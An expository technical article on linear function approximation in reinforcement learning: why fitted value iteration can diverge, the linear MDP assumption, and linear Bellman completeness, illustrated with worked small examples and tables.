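# Linear MDPs and linear value iteration: when the Bellman operator keeps linear functions linear

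## Value iteration with linear features, and how it can diverge

Value iteration finds the best actions in a sequential decision problem, where someone repeatedly picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new situation partly by chance. It starts with a guess at how much future reward each situation offers, then repeatedly improves the guess by looking one step ahead. This always leads to the right answer when a table stores one number for every situation. Most interesting problems have far too many situations for a table, so practitioners use a formula instead. The simplest useful formula is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, called features.

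In the historical notes to *On-policy Prediction with Approximation*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto trace this idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which scored positions by a linear combination of features, and to work on dynamic programming that Bellman and Dreyfus published the same year. Value iteration with fitted weights often works, but it lacks the convergence guarantee it has with a table of values, and it can diverge even on a problem with two states and no rewards. Much depends on whether looking one step ahead from a linear function produces another linear function.

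### Decision processes and the Bellman operator

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In the finite-horizon version, an episode lasts H steps. At step h, the decision-maker observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward with mean rₕ(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step.

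The Q-function of a policy gives the expected total reward from step h onward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q* value in each state.

The Bellman operator Tₕ turns a guess f about values at the next step into a guess about values at this one:

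(Tₕ f)(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) ], where s′ follows Pₕ(· | s, a).

The Bellman operator Tₕ adds the immediate reward to the average, over possible next states, of the best value available there. One application of the operator is called a backup. Exact value iteration sets the value after the last step to zero, since no reward remains, and then computes Qₕ* = Tₕ Qₕ₊₁* for h = H, H − 1, down to 1. After H backups it has Q* at every step. The discounted version has no last step. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and its backup multiplies the expectation by γ. Q* is the only function that this backup leaves unchanged.

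### Features and least-squares value iteration

A feature map φ assigns each state-action pair a vector of d numbers, and a linear function of the features has the form f(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w for some weight vector w. For example, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, described a state of the computer game Tetris by 200 squares, each full or empty, plus one of seven falling pieces. A table over all those combinations would be far too large, so they used two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it.

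Suppose φ(s, a) lists the number 1, the height and the hole count of the wall after a placement, with weights 50, −2 and −4. A placement that leaves a wall of height 6 with one hole scores 50 − 12 − 4 = 34. One that leaves height 5 with three holes scores 50 − 10 − 12 = 28, so the greedy choice is the first placement. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy kept a separate value for each pair of height and hole count, which takes up to 21 × 201 = 4,221 numbers, compared with three weights for the linear form.

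Features don't have to be hand-made counts. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, suggests a fixed neural-network embedding or polynomials. A feature map with one indicator for every state-action pair is equivalent to using the full table.

Least-squares value iteration (LSVI) runs the backward recursion with a regression in place of each exact backup:

1. Set the estimated value after the last step to zero, and begin at h = H.
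2. Collect N samples for step h, each consisting of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ, a reward rᵢ and a next state sᵢ′.
3. Form a target for each sample from the weights already fitted for the following step: yᵢ = rᵢ + maxₐ′ φ(sᵢ′, a′)·wₕ₊₁. At the last step the target is just the reward.
4. Choose wₕ to minimise the sum of squared differences between φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)·wₕ and yᵢ.
5. Move back one step and repeat from the second item until h = 1. The resulting policy takes, in each state, the action with the largest φ(s, a)·wₕ.

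Each pass through step 4 is a linear regression whose target function depends on the previous fit. The average target at (s, a) is (Tₕ Q̂ₕ₊₁)(s, a), the backup of the previous estimate Q̂ₕ₊₁, which has the fitted weights wₕ₊₁. In ordinary regression the function behind the data is fixed, so reasoning from it is misleading here. Brantley and Kakade, in *RL with Linear Features*, call the temptation to do so an "intuition trap".

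Even when Q* is exactly linear at every step, the regression in linear value iteration can be biased. The backup maps Qₕ₊₁* to Qₕ*, which is also linear, so a regression on targets built from Qₕ₊₁* would be sound. But the targets are built from the estimate Q̂ₕ₊₁, which differs slightly from Qₕ₊₁* because of sampling noise. The linearity of Q* does not imply that the backup of Q̂ₕ₊₁ is linear. It may well not be, and then the regression has a bias that more data will not remove.

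### Why exact backups converge and fitted ones may not

In the discounted setting, exact value iteration shrinks the error of any initial guess. If two guesses f and g differ by at most ε at every state-action pair, their best next-step values also differ by at most ε, and so do the averages of those values over next states. The rewards cancel when one backup is subtracted from the other, and the factor γ reduces the gap to at most γε, which makes the backup a contraction. Since the backup leaves Q* unchanged, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, twenty sweeps reduce it to at most 36 per cent of its starting size. The finite-horizon backup has no γ, but it never increases the largest error, and it runs only H times.

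Least squares projects the targets onto the set of linear functions by finding the nearest one in summed squared error. This projection never moves two functions further apart in that measure, but it can increase the largest difference between them. Suppose two states have a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the target is 1 in both. The best weight is (1×1 + 2×1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.6, which gives fitted values of 0.6 and 1.2. The second value is a fifth larger than either target, because a line through the origin cannot match both targets and least squares trades off the two errors.

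The backup shrinks the largest error and the projection can't increase the squared error, but neither property guarantees that alternating them will converge.

### Divergence with two states

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's counterexample uses the same two states and single feature. The first state always leads to the second, the second always leads back to itself, and there are no decisions to make. Every reward is zero (the original uses costs, which makes no difference here), so the true value of both states is zero, and the weight w = 0 represents it exactly.

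Start with some weight w, so that the estimates are w and 2w. Both states move to the second state, whose estimate is 2w, so the backup assigns 2γw to both. Least squares now has to fit the constant 2γw with a multiple of (1, 2), and by the calculation above the new weight is 0.6 × 2γw = (6γ/5)w. One sweep multiplies the weight by 6γ/5. For any γ above 5/6 this factor exceeds one, and the weight grows without limit from every starting point except zero. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14:

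| Sweeps | Fitted weight | Fitted value of second state | Same value under exact value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 3.85 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 7.41 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 13.7 | 27.5 | 0.72 |

Value iteration fails here because the backup of any linear function is constant across the two states, while linear functions are proportional to (1, 2). Only the zero function is both, so closure fails for every nonzero weight. The calculation has no noise, the regression covers every state, and the feature can represent the true value exactly. A feature that equals 1 in both states also represents the true value exactly with a single weight, but it makes the linear functions closed under the backup. They are now constant, as are their backups, and each sweep multiplies the weight by γ.

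LSVI starts from zero, where the two-state example is stable without noise, but noisy rewards can still make it diverge. In *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues ran a version with an added terminal state backward over a finite horizon. They added random noise of plus or minus one half to each reward and drew 1,000 samples per step, spread evenly over the two states. By the standard error formula, the first fitted weight is off by only about 0.01. Without discounting, each step back multiplies that error by roughly 6/5, so it passes 1 after about 25 steps. In their experiment, the error of the least-squares method diverged rapidly as the horizon grew.

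Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) help explain this failure in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the fixed point of linear value fitting is the value function of an approximate linear model that predicts the next feature vector from the current one. In the two-state problem, the feature either goes from 1 to 2 or stays at 2, so the least-squares model multiplies it by 6/5 at each step. The real feature stops changing after at most one step, but the model's feature keeps growing by a fifth. If that growth outpaces discounting, the model assigns unbounded value to some states. Parr and colleagues also showed that this can't happen when the linear model predicts the expected next features without error.

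### Early examples, and a dispute about sampling

Researchers had already seen value iteration fail on tasks that look less contrived than the two-state problem. In the 1995 paper *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore tested it on a continuous gridworld, a unit square with the goal in the upper right corner, where each step covers 0.05 and costs 0.5. The optimal cost from a point (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, which is linear. With linear regression on 256 random states, value iteration needed over 500 iterations to reach the optimum, and Boyan and Moore classed the result as "lucky". With quadratic regression, which can represent the same linear function and fits every set of targets more closely, value iteration diverged, and the final policy led away from the goal.

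The intermediate functions are again the cause. After m exact backups from zero, the estimate is the lowest cost of any m-step path. This function is flat at 0.5m over most of the square and slopes down to zero near the goal in one corner. A quadratic fitted to this shape is too low at the opposite corner. The next backup therefore underestimates the cost of moving toward that corner, and the error grows. Boyan and Moore also saw divergence with more flexible methods, including locally weighted regression on a gridworld with puddles and a neural network on a car-on-a-hill task.

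Also in 1995, Leemon Baird published a small linear counterexample that diverges even when each sweep updates every state exactly once, with no randomness. A method can also converge to a bad answer. In Bertsekas's *Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, the process moves down a chain of states, and the estimate for state i is i times a single weight. Temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate toward the next one along a simulated path, converges in this example, but its purely one-step form converges to roughly the negative of the fit that complete observed costs would give.

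Sutton (1995) replied to Boyan and Moore in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, concluding more optimistically that reinforcement learning can work robustly with function approximators. Boyan and Moore had proposed replacing one-step backups with the outcomes of full simulated runs, but Sutton found that this substantially worsened performance. He also suggested that the failures differed from the successes in sampling states at frequencies unrelated to how often the process visits them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, gave this suggestion a theoretical basis by proving that linear temporal-difference learning converges under on-line sampling, where the states come from running the process itself.

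The two-state example supports Sutton's argument, at least for a fixed policy. If a fraction p of the samples comes from the first state, one sweep multiplies the weight by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.95, this factor exceeds one only when p is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A long run of the process spends almost all its time in the second state, so p is close to zero and the weight shrinks. This defence is valid but limited, because a planner searching for the optimal policy has to value actions that its data-collecting policy rarely takes, and how often the optimal policy visits each state is unknown until the problem is solved.

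### Change the regression, or assume more

One way to avoid divergence is to replace ordinary least squares. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, analysed fitting methods as expansions or contractions and proved convergence for a class that includes nearest-neighbour averaging. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between two value functions, so the backup followed by the fit is still a contraction. Lizotte (2011), in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*, kept the linear form but constrained the regression so that it never increases the largest error.

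Zanette and colleagues compute backups only at selected anchor points and write every other feature vector as a combination of the anchors' features, with coefficients as small as possible. In the two-state problem, this means estimating the second state's value and halving it for the first, which keeps the error stable. When the anchors' features surround all the others, errors add up over the horizon instead of multiplying. However, this can require a number of anchors exponential in d, which cancels much of the saving expected from linear features.

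The alternative is to keep least squares and make an assumption about how the features fit the process. The literature uses three such assumptions. Under the linear MDP assumption, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the feature map, so the backup of every function is linear, even if the function itself is not. Under linear Bellman completeness, or closure, the backup of every linear function is linear. As Jamieson notes, this implies that Q* is linear, since repeated backups of the zero function produce it. Under realizability, particular value functions are linear, either Q* alone or, in a stronger version, the Q-function of every policy. The two-state example satisfies the stronger version.

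## The linear MDP: assuming that transitions are linear

Under the linear MDP assumption, every regression in LSVI has a linear target, whatever the previous regression produced. This is the strongest of the three assumptions and the easiest to work with.

### The definition

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call an MDP linear in a known feature map φ if, at every step h, there are d signed measures μₕ⁽¹⁾, …, μₕ⁽ᵈ⁾ over the states and a vector θₕ of d numbers such that, for every state-action pair,

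Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μₕ(s′) and rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θₕ.

A signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that its values can be negative and need not sum to one. With finitely many states, it is a list of one number per state. The vector μₕ(s′) contains the d measures' values at state s′. With a continuum of states, the same equation holds for the probability of each set of states. The learner knows φ but not μₕ or θₕ.

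In a linear MDP, the probability of moving to each next state is a weighted sum of the features. The next state itself need not be a linear function of the current state and control plus noise, as it is in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. The policy need not be linear either.

The definition also requires that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each feature vector have length at most 1, and that θₕ and the vector of the measures' totals, μₕ(S), each have length at most √d. Jin and colleagues show that, under these limits, the weights of any policy's Q-function have length at most 2H√d. Without a limit on the weights, tiny differences between feature vectors could produce large differences in value, and a regression would need far more data to detect them.

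Strictly, a limit on the totals is too weak for the bound, because positive and negative amounts can cancel. A measure with +5 on one state and −5 on another has a total of zero, but weighting a function that equals 1 on the first state and 0 on the second by this measure gives a sum of 5. *Linear MDPs*, by Brantley and Kakade, gives the condition the bound needs: for every bounded function f of the next state, the vector Σ f(s′)μₕ(s′) has length at most √d times the largest absolute value of f.

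### Where the definition came from

Jin and colleagues credit the linear MDP to two older papers, both mainly about linear value functions. *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning* (Bradtke and Barto, 1996) introduced a least-squares method for estimating the value function of a fixed policy. Its convergence theorems assume as many linearly independent features as there are non-absorbing states. With that many features, every function of those states is linear in the features, so the transition probabilities are trivially linear too.

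Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied a method related to value iteration that updates the weights after each sample. They assumed that the policy collecting the data quickly settles into a stable pattern of visits, and that each feature has absolute value 1 at some state-action pair where all the other features are zero. The second assumption lets them fit the weights without increasing the largest error, much as Gordon's averaging methods do. Their proof does not require linear transitions.

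Yang and Wang (2019) used this transition model in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*. They wrote P(s′ | s, a) as a sum of products of known features φₖ(s, a) and unknown functions ψₖ(s′), and gave an algorithm whose sample size grows with the number of features rather than the number of states. The algorithm needs a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any requested state-action pair.

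Yang and Wang put no condition on the rewards, so in their model a Q-function is a linear combination of the features and the reward function. If the reward function is known, adding it to the features as one more coordinate makes the model satisfy the later definition, up to rescaling. Jin and colleagues then removed the need for a simulator.

Papers still differ in what they call a linear MDP. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls an MDP linear if the backup for every fixed policy maps linear functions to linear functions, a condition closer to Bellman completeness.

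### Why every backup is linear

Let V be any bounded function of the next state. Its backup at (s, a) is the reward plus the expected value of V, and substituting the two linear formulas gives

rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·θₕ + Σ [φ(s, a)·μₕ(s′)] V(s′) = φ(s, a)·[θₕ + Σ V(s′) μₕ(s′)],

where each sum runs over next states s′. Since φ(s, a) does not depend on s′, it comes out of the sum. What remains in the last bracket is a fixed vector of d numbers, the same for every state and action:

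w = θₕ + ∫ V dμₕ,

with the integral standing for the sum when there are infinitely many states. Nothing in the derivation uses the shape of V.

For the Bellman operator, V(s′) is the maximum of f(s′, a′) over actions a′. A maximum of linear functions is usually not linear, which is why linear functions are so often not closed under backups. But the operator then averages V(s′) over next states, and in a linear MDP this average is linear even when V is not.

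The same formula gives the Q-function of every policy, however complicated, including Q*. At step h, the Q-function of a policy π is the backup of Vₕ₊₁^π, the policy's expected reward from the next step on. Since Vₕ₊₁^π is bounded between 0 and H, Qₕ^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w with w = θₕ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁^π dμₕ.

Algorithms can also alter their estimates between regressions. Those that must explore usually add a bonus to actions whose features the data cover poorly, then clip the result at H. The altered estimate is not linear, so the next regression could be biased if we assume only that the backups of linear functions are linear. Brantley and Kakade point out that in a linear MDP the target remains exactly linear after the maximum, the bonus and the clipping.

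In a linear MDP, a linear model can also predict the expected next features without error, because each coordinate of the next feature vector is a bounded function of the next state and its expectation is therefore linear in the current features. Parr and colleagues found that error-free prediction of this kind is sufficient to prevent divergence for a fixed policy.

### An example with two features and three states

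Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C, and two actions, left and right. The feature vectors have the form (p, 1 − p), where p depends on the state and action. The first measure puts 0.8 on A, 0.2 on B and nothing on C. The second puts nothing on A, 0.4 on B and 0.6 on C. The reward vector is θ = (1, 0), so the reward equals p.

Suppose the next-state values are V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 and V(C) = 5. No linear function of these features produces this V as its best value over the two actions. A linear function can only rise or only fall as p grows, so its best values can't peak at B, as V does.

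V averages 0.2 × 10 = 2 under the first measure and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 under the second. Adding θ gives the backup's weights, w = (3, 7).

| State and action | Features | To A | To B | To C | Reward | Backup of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| A, right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 |
| B, left | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 |
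| B, right | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 6 |
| C, left | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 |
| C, right | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 7 |

For example, going left in B earns 0.75 now and an expected 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.25 later, a total of 4. The weights also give 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4. The two calculations agree for the other five rows too.

If we clip V at 8 and add a bonus of 1 in state A, the values become 1, 8 and 5. The two averages change to 2.4 and 6.2, and the weights to (3.4, 6.2). Two weights still describe the new backup exactly.

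The same process also shows why the definition allows negative amounts. If we replace the features (p, 1 − p) with (1, p), ignoring the limit on their length, the first measure must be (0, 0.4, 0.6) and the second must be the difference between the two old ones, (0.8, −0.2, −0.6). The second is no longer a probability distribution, but every transition probability stays the same. The new weights for the original V are (7, −4), which again give 7 − 0.75 × 4 = 4 for going left in B.

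### Tables and mixtures

Any MDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear MDP if the feature map has one indicator for every state-action pair, which makes d the number of pairs. The measure for each indicator is its pair's transition distribution, and the matching entry of θₕ is the pair's reward. The assumption is therefore meaningful only when d is much smaller than the number of state-action pairs. This case also explains the √d in the definition, because a vector of d entries, each at most 1 in absolute value, has Euclidean norm at most √d.

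In the mixture case, the features of each state-action pair are non-negative and sum to one, and each measure is a probability distribution. Drawing the next state is then equivalent to picking one of d components at random, with probabilities φ(s, a), and sampling from that component. The three-state example has this form. Yang and Wang connect the mixture case to soft state aggregation, an older model in which each state is a blend of a few hidden meta-states.

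The assumption is easiest to justify when the next state is drawn from a mixture of a few distributions. Suppose a company's choice of where to place an advert determines the probability that the next visitor comes from each of ten audience groups. The state is the visitor's full profile, which can take billions of values. If the company knows these probabilities for each placement, and the rewards are linear in them, ten features are enough, and the company doesn't need to know how profiles vary within a group.

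Yang and Wang give a condition under which a general linear model reduces to a mixture. There must be as many anchor state-action pairs as features, and every other pair's feature vector must be a weighted average of the anchors' vectors. A change of coordinates then turns the features into probabilities, and each measure into the transition distribution of one anchor. In the three-state example, the anchors are going left in A and going right in C. Robust methods with d-rectangular uncertainty sets also use the mixture form, because they perturb each component separately.

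### What the assumption rules out

The transition probabilities form a matrix with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every next state. In a linear MDP this matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. In the three-state example, all six rows are mixtures of two measures. No new action could lead to B with certainty, whatever its features, because no combination of the two measures puts all the probability on B.

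This is a severe limit when each action has only a few possible outcomes. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, prove that d must be at least S/U, where S is the number of states and U is the largest number of states reachable in one step. The bound follows if every state is reachable from somewhere. All rows of the transition matrix are linear combinations of at most d of them. If none of those d rows leads to a certain state, then no row does, so together they must reach all S states. Each reaches at most U states, so dU must be at least S.

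A robot on a grid of a million cells that can reach at most ten cells in one step therefore needs at least 100,000 features. If transitions are deterministic, the same argument shows that we need at least as many features as states. In Tetris, a placement determines the next wall and only the next piece is random, so each placement can lead to seven states. With three features (a constant, the height and the hole count), the whole game could have at most 21 reachable states. Tetris has far more, so it is not close to being a linear MDP with those features.

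The other restriction comes from probabilities summing to one. Summing Pₕ(s′ | s, a) over all next states gives φ(s, a)·μₕ(S) = 1 for every state and action, so all feature vectors must lie on one hyperplane that misses the origin. Equivalently, some fixed set of weights must produce the constant function 1. The products φ(s, a)·μₕ(s′) must also be non-negative, which in the three-state example restricts p to values between 0 and 1.

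Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state counterexample fails this test. Its single feature equals 1 in one state and 2 in the other, so the total μ(S) would have to be both 1 and 1/2. If the feature instead equals 1 in both states, the example passes and is a linear MDP with d = 1.

### Unboundedly many unknowns

The transition model can be large even when there are few features. In Yang and Wang, it has S × d unknown numbers, one for each pair of next state and feature, so it grows with the number of states even if d is 2. Jin and colleagues note that with infinitely many states, the model has "infinite degrees of freedom". No algorithm can then guarantee from finitely many samples that its estimated transition distributions are close to the true ones everywhere.

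Other models called "linear" have far fewer unknowns. Brantley and Kakade describe one in which the next state has a known feature vector ψ(s′), and the transition probability is ψ(s′)ᵀW φ(s, a) for an unknown d × d matrix W. This is a special case of a linear MDP with only d² unknowns, however many states there are. Yang and Wang's *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space* (2019) presents MatrixRL, an exploration algorithm that learns a low-dimensional transition model of this kind. In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are a combination of known models with a few unknown weights.

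In *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier guarantees nearly independent of the horizon covered only tabular MDPs and linear mixture MDPs, because those guarantees could depend on the size of the model. The model in a linear MDP can be exponentially large or even uncountable, so the researchers needed a different approach.

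LSVI avoids the problem because it never estimates the full model. It needs only the d weights in θₕ + ∫ V dμₕ to back up a particular V, and it can estimate those by regression. In the three-state example, two weights replace a table of 18 probabilities, and two would still be enough with a million states. This is why Jin and colleagues say that their version of LSVI can be viewed as "model-free", even though its underlying assumption is about the transition model.

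### Approximately linear transitions

Real transition probabilities are rarely exactly linear in the chosen features. Jin and colleagues therefore define a ζ-approximate linear MDP, in which some choice of measures and reward vector approximates the true transitions and rewards at every state-action pair. The rewards must differ by at most ζ in absolute value, and the next-state distributions by at most ζ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. The size limits are the same as in the exact definition.

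Small errors in the model then produce small errors in the backup. If V lies between 0 and H, replacing the true transitions with the linear ones changes the expected value of V by at most Hζ, and the error in the reward adds at most ζ. The Q-function of every policy is therefore within 2Hζ of a linear function. With 20 steps and ζ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 20.

However, total variation is a strict measure. Suppose two state-action pairs have the same features but lead deterministically to different states. A linear model has to predict the same next-state distribution for both, so its total variation error is at least 1/2 for one of them. This holds even if the two next states are equally valuable and differ only in an irrelevant detail.

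### Whether the assumption is too strong

Jin and colleagues concede that assuming linear transitions "could be strong in practice", but say their proof needs less. It requires the expected value of V to be linear only for the functions V that the algorithm can produce, each of which is a maximum over actions of a linear function plus a bonus, clipped at H.

This reply is persuasive when the state contains details that the features leave out. Suppose state C in the example splits into two versions, C₁ and C₂, whose actions have the same features. Every V that the algorithm produces depends on a state only through the features of its actions, so it gives C₁ and C₂ the same value. The total probability of reaching C₁ or C₂ must still be linear in the features, but the backups stay linear even if the way that probability divides between them depends arbitrarily on the state and action. The weaker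 condition therefore allows irrelevant variation, such as background pixels in an image, that would violate the original assumption.

The weaker condition relaxes the assumption much less when the features distinguish the states, because the algorithm can then produce a wide range of functions V, and each one adds a requirement on the transitions. Jin and colleagues say that the condition is useful when the feature map has extra structure that keeps this class of functions small. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if the backup for every fixed policy keeps linear functions linear, then the transitions must be linear. Bellman completeness requires less, since its backup always takes the best next action.

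## Bellman completeness: assuming only that linear functions map to linear functions

The linear MDP assumption makes the backup of every function linear, but plain LSVI only ever backs up linear functions. The estimate it carries from one step to the next always has the form φ(s, a)·w. Each regression therefore has a linear target as long as the backups of such functions are linear, and linear Bellman completeness, or closure, assumes just this. For every step h and every weight vector w, there must be a weight vector w⁺ such that, at every state-action pair,

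φ(s, a)·w⁺ = rₕ(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ φ(s′, a′)·w ].

### What value iteration needs

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, justify closure by explaining that it makes every regression in LSVI well-specified, meaning that some linear function equals the average target at every state-action pair. They cite older results by Munos and Szepesvári that closure is sufficient for LSVI when the data are exploratory enough.

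Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, also call closure necessary for LSVI, because LSVI can diverge without it. Closure is necessary for a general guarantee, but LSVI can converge on some problems without it. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, closure fails at every discount factor γ, yet the fitted weight shrinks to the correct value of zero when γ is below 5/6.

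Closure constrains both the rewards and the transitions. If w is zero, the backup is just the reward, so the rewards must be linear in the features. Subtracting the reward from the backup leaves the expected value of Vw(s′) = maxₐ′ φ(s′, a′)·w, which must also be linear in the current features. We can call Vw the greedy value function of w, since it gives the value of the best action under w. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) write that the transitions need only have a linear effect on greedy value functions.

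### Inherent Bellman error

Closure rarely holds exactly, so it helps to measure how badly it fails. The inherent Bellman error, as Zanette and colleagues define it, is the maximum over steps h of

sup over w′ in Bₕ₊₁ of inf over w in Bₕ of sup over (s, a) of | φₕ(s, a)·w − (Tₕ Qw′)(s, a) |,

where Qw′(s′, a′) = φₕ₊₁(s′, a′)·w′ and the feature map may differ between steps. "Sup" and "inf" mean the largest and smallest values, or the limits that those values approach.

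The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The expression between the bars is the gap between a candidate linear function and the backup at one state-action pair. The inner sup takes the largest such gap, so one badly fitted pair makes it large even if all the others fit perfectly. The inf minimizes this largest gap over the candidate weights w. The outer sup takes the worst case over the next-step weights w′, whose backups may be harder or easier to approximate, and the maximum takes the worst case over steps.

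The set Bₕ contains the weight vectors whose linear functions stay between −D and D, for some constant D. Some limit is necessary because doubling w′ doubles its greedy value function. If the backup of even one greedy value function were not linear, scaling up w′ could make the gap as large as we liked. For the case of zero error, Zanette and colleagues drop the limit and allow all weight vectors.

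In the two-state example, the feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and both states lead to the second. With D = 1, the weight can be at most 1/2 in size. A next-step weight of 1/2 gives the second state a value of 1, so without discounting the backup is 1 in both states. The closest allowed candidate also has weight 1/2. Its values are 1/2 and 1, so its error is 1/2 in the first state. No other next-step weight leads to a larger error, so the inherent Bellman error is 1/2.

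Zanette and colleagues apply this definition to plain linear functions, so it guarantees nothing about the backup of a function with an exploration bonus. Some other definitions also cover functions with these bonuses and functions that an algorithm has clipped. They are harder to satisfy because more functions must have accurate backups.

Definitions also differ in how they limit the length of the weight vectors. Zanette and colleagues assume that weights in Bₕ have length at most √d, and Golowich and Moitra make a similar assumption. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* that such limits exclude problems that closure ought to include. In one of their examples, the starting state has a value close to 1 and a feature vector of length √p, for arbitrarily small p. The weights must then have length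 at least about 1/√p, which is 100 for p = 0.0001. The process has linear transitions, but it violates the size limits in Jin and colleagues' definition of a linear MDP.

An even stricter rule, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Song and colleagues, requires that a backup never lengthen the weight vector. This rule can fail even in a tabular problem. Suppose S states all lead to one final state with a reward of 1, and each state has its own indicator feature. The final state's value needs a single weight of 1, but its backup needs a weight of 1 for each of the S earlier states, so the vector's length grows from 1 to √S. It grows because more states have a value of 1, even though the largest value is unchanged.

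### A linear system with quadratic features

The linear quadratic regulator is the best-known process that has closure but not linear transitions. Its next state is linear in the current state and action, apart from noise, and its reward is quadratic. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides *Learning with Linear Bellman Completion & Generative Model* use an example with a two-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action and ten features: the constant 1, the three variables, their squares and their pairwise products.

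A one-dimensional version needs just four features. Let the next state be s′ = s + a + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and let the reward be −s² − a². The controller wants to keep the state near zero without using large actions. The features are 1, s², sa and a², so a linear function has the form

f(s, a) = c + w₁s² + w₂sa + w₃a².

If w₃ is negative, f is highest at a = −w₂s/(2w₃), where its value is c + ks² with k = w₁ − w₂²/(4w₃). Maximising over actions has turned one quadratic into another. The expected next-step value is c + k(s + a)² + kσ², since the noise adds its variance to the expected square. Expanding (s + a)² gives s² + 2sa + a², so the backup is again a weighted sum of the four features. Starting from the reward at the last step, we get:

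| Steps left | Weight on 1 | Weight on s² | Weight on sa | Weight on a² | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −σ² | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.5s |
| 3 | −2.5σ² | −2.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.6s |

The transitions are not linear in these features. If they were, the probability that the next state lands in any given set, such as the positive numbers, would be a quadratic function of s and a. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and a quadratic that is bounded over the whole plane must be constant, so the next state would be independent of the current state and action.

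The regulator doesn't strictly meet the definition of closure for every weight vector. If f gives a² a positive weight, f grows without bound as the action gets larger, so the maximum is infinite. Wu and colleagues therefore say that closure covers the regulator only for a convex subset of linear functions. In the one-dimensional version, this subset can be the functions whose quadratic part is never positive, because their backups are finite and stay within it. A learner has to keep its fitted functions inside the subset.

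### Closure without linear transitions

A much smaller process, with two steps, has closure for every weight vector. The starting state has two actions, both with a single feature equal to 1 and no reward. One leads to state s₁ and the other to state s₂. Each of these states has two actions, with features +1 and −1, and the reward is half the feature.

At the second step, a linear function with weight θ gives the two actions the values θ and −θ. The larger value is |θ| in both s₁ and s₂, so the backup is |θ| for both first-step actions. Both of these actions have feature 1, so the weight |θ| represents the backup exactly. The second-step backup is the reward, which has weight 1/2. Closure therefore holds, and the inherent Bellman error is zero.

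The transitions, however, are not linear. In a linear MDP, two actions with the same features must have the same next-state distribution, but here one always leads to s₁ and the other always leads to s₂. Some policies also have nonlinear Q-functions:

| Quantity at the first step | Action leading to s₁ | Action leading to s₂ | Weight that gives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of weight θ | ∣θ∣ | ∣θ∣ | ∣θ∣ |
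| Probability of reaching s₁ | 1 | 0 | none |
| Q-function: always choose +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q-function: always choose −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Q-function: choose +1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ | 1/2 | −1/2 | none |

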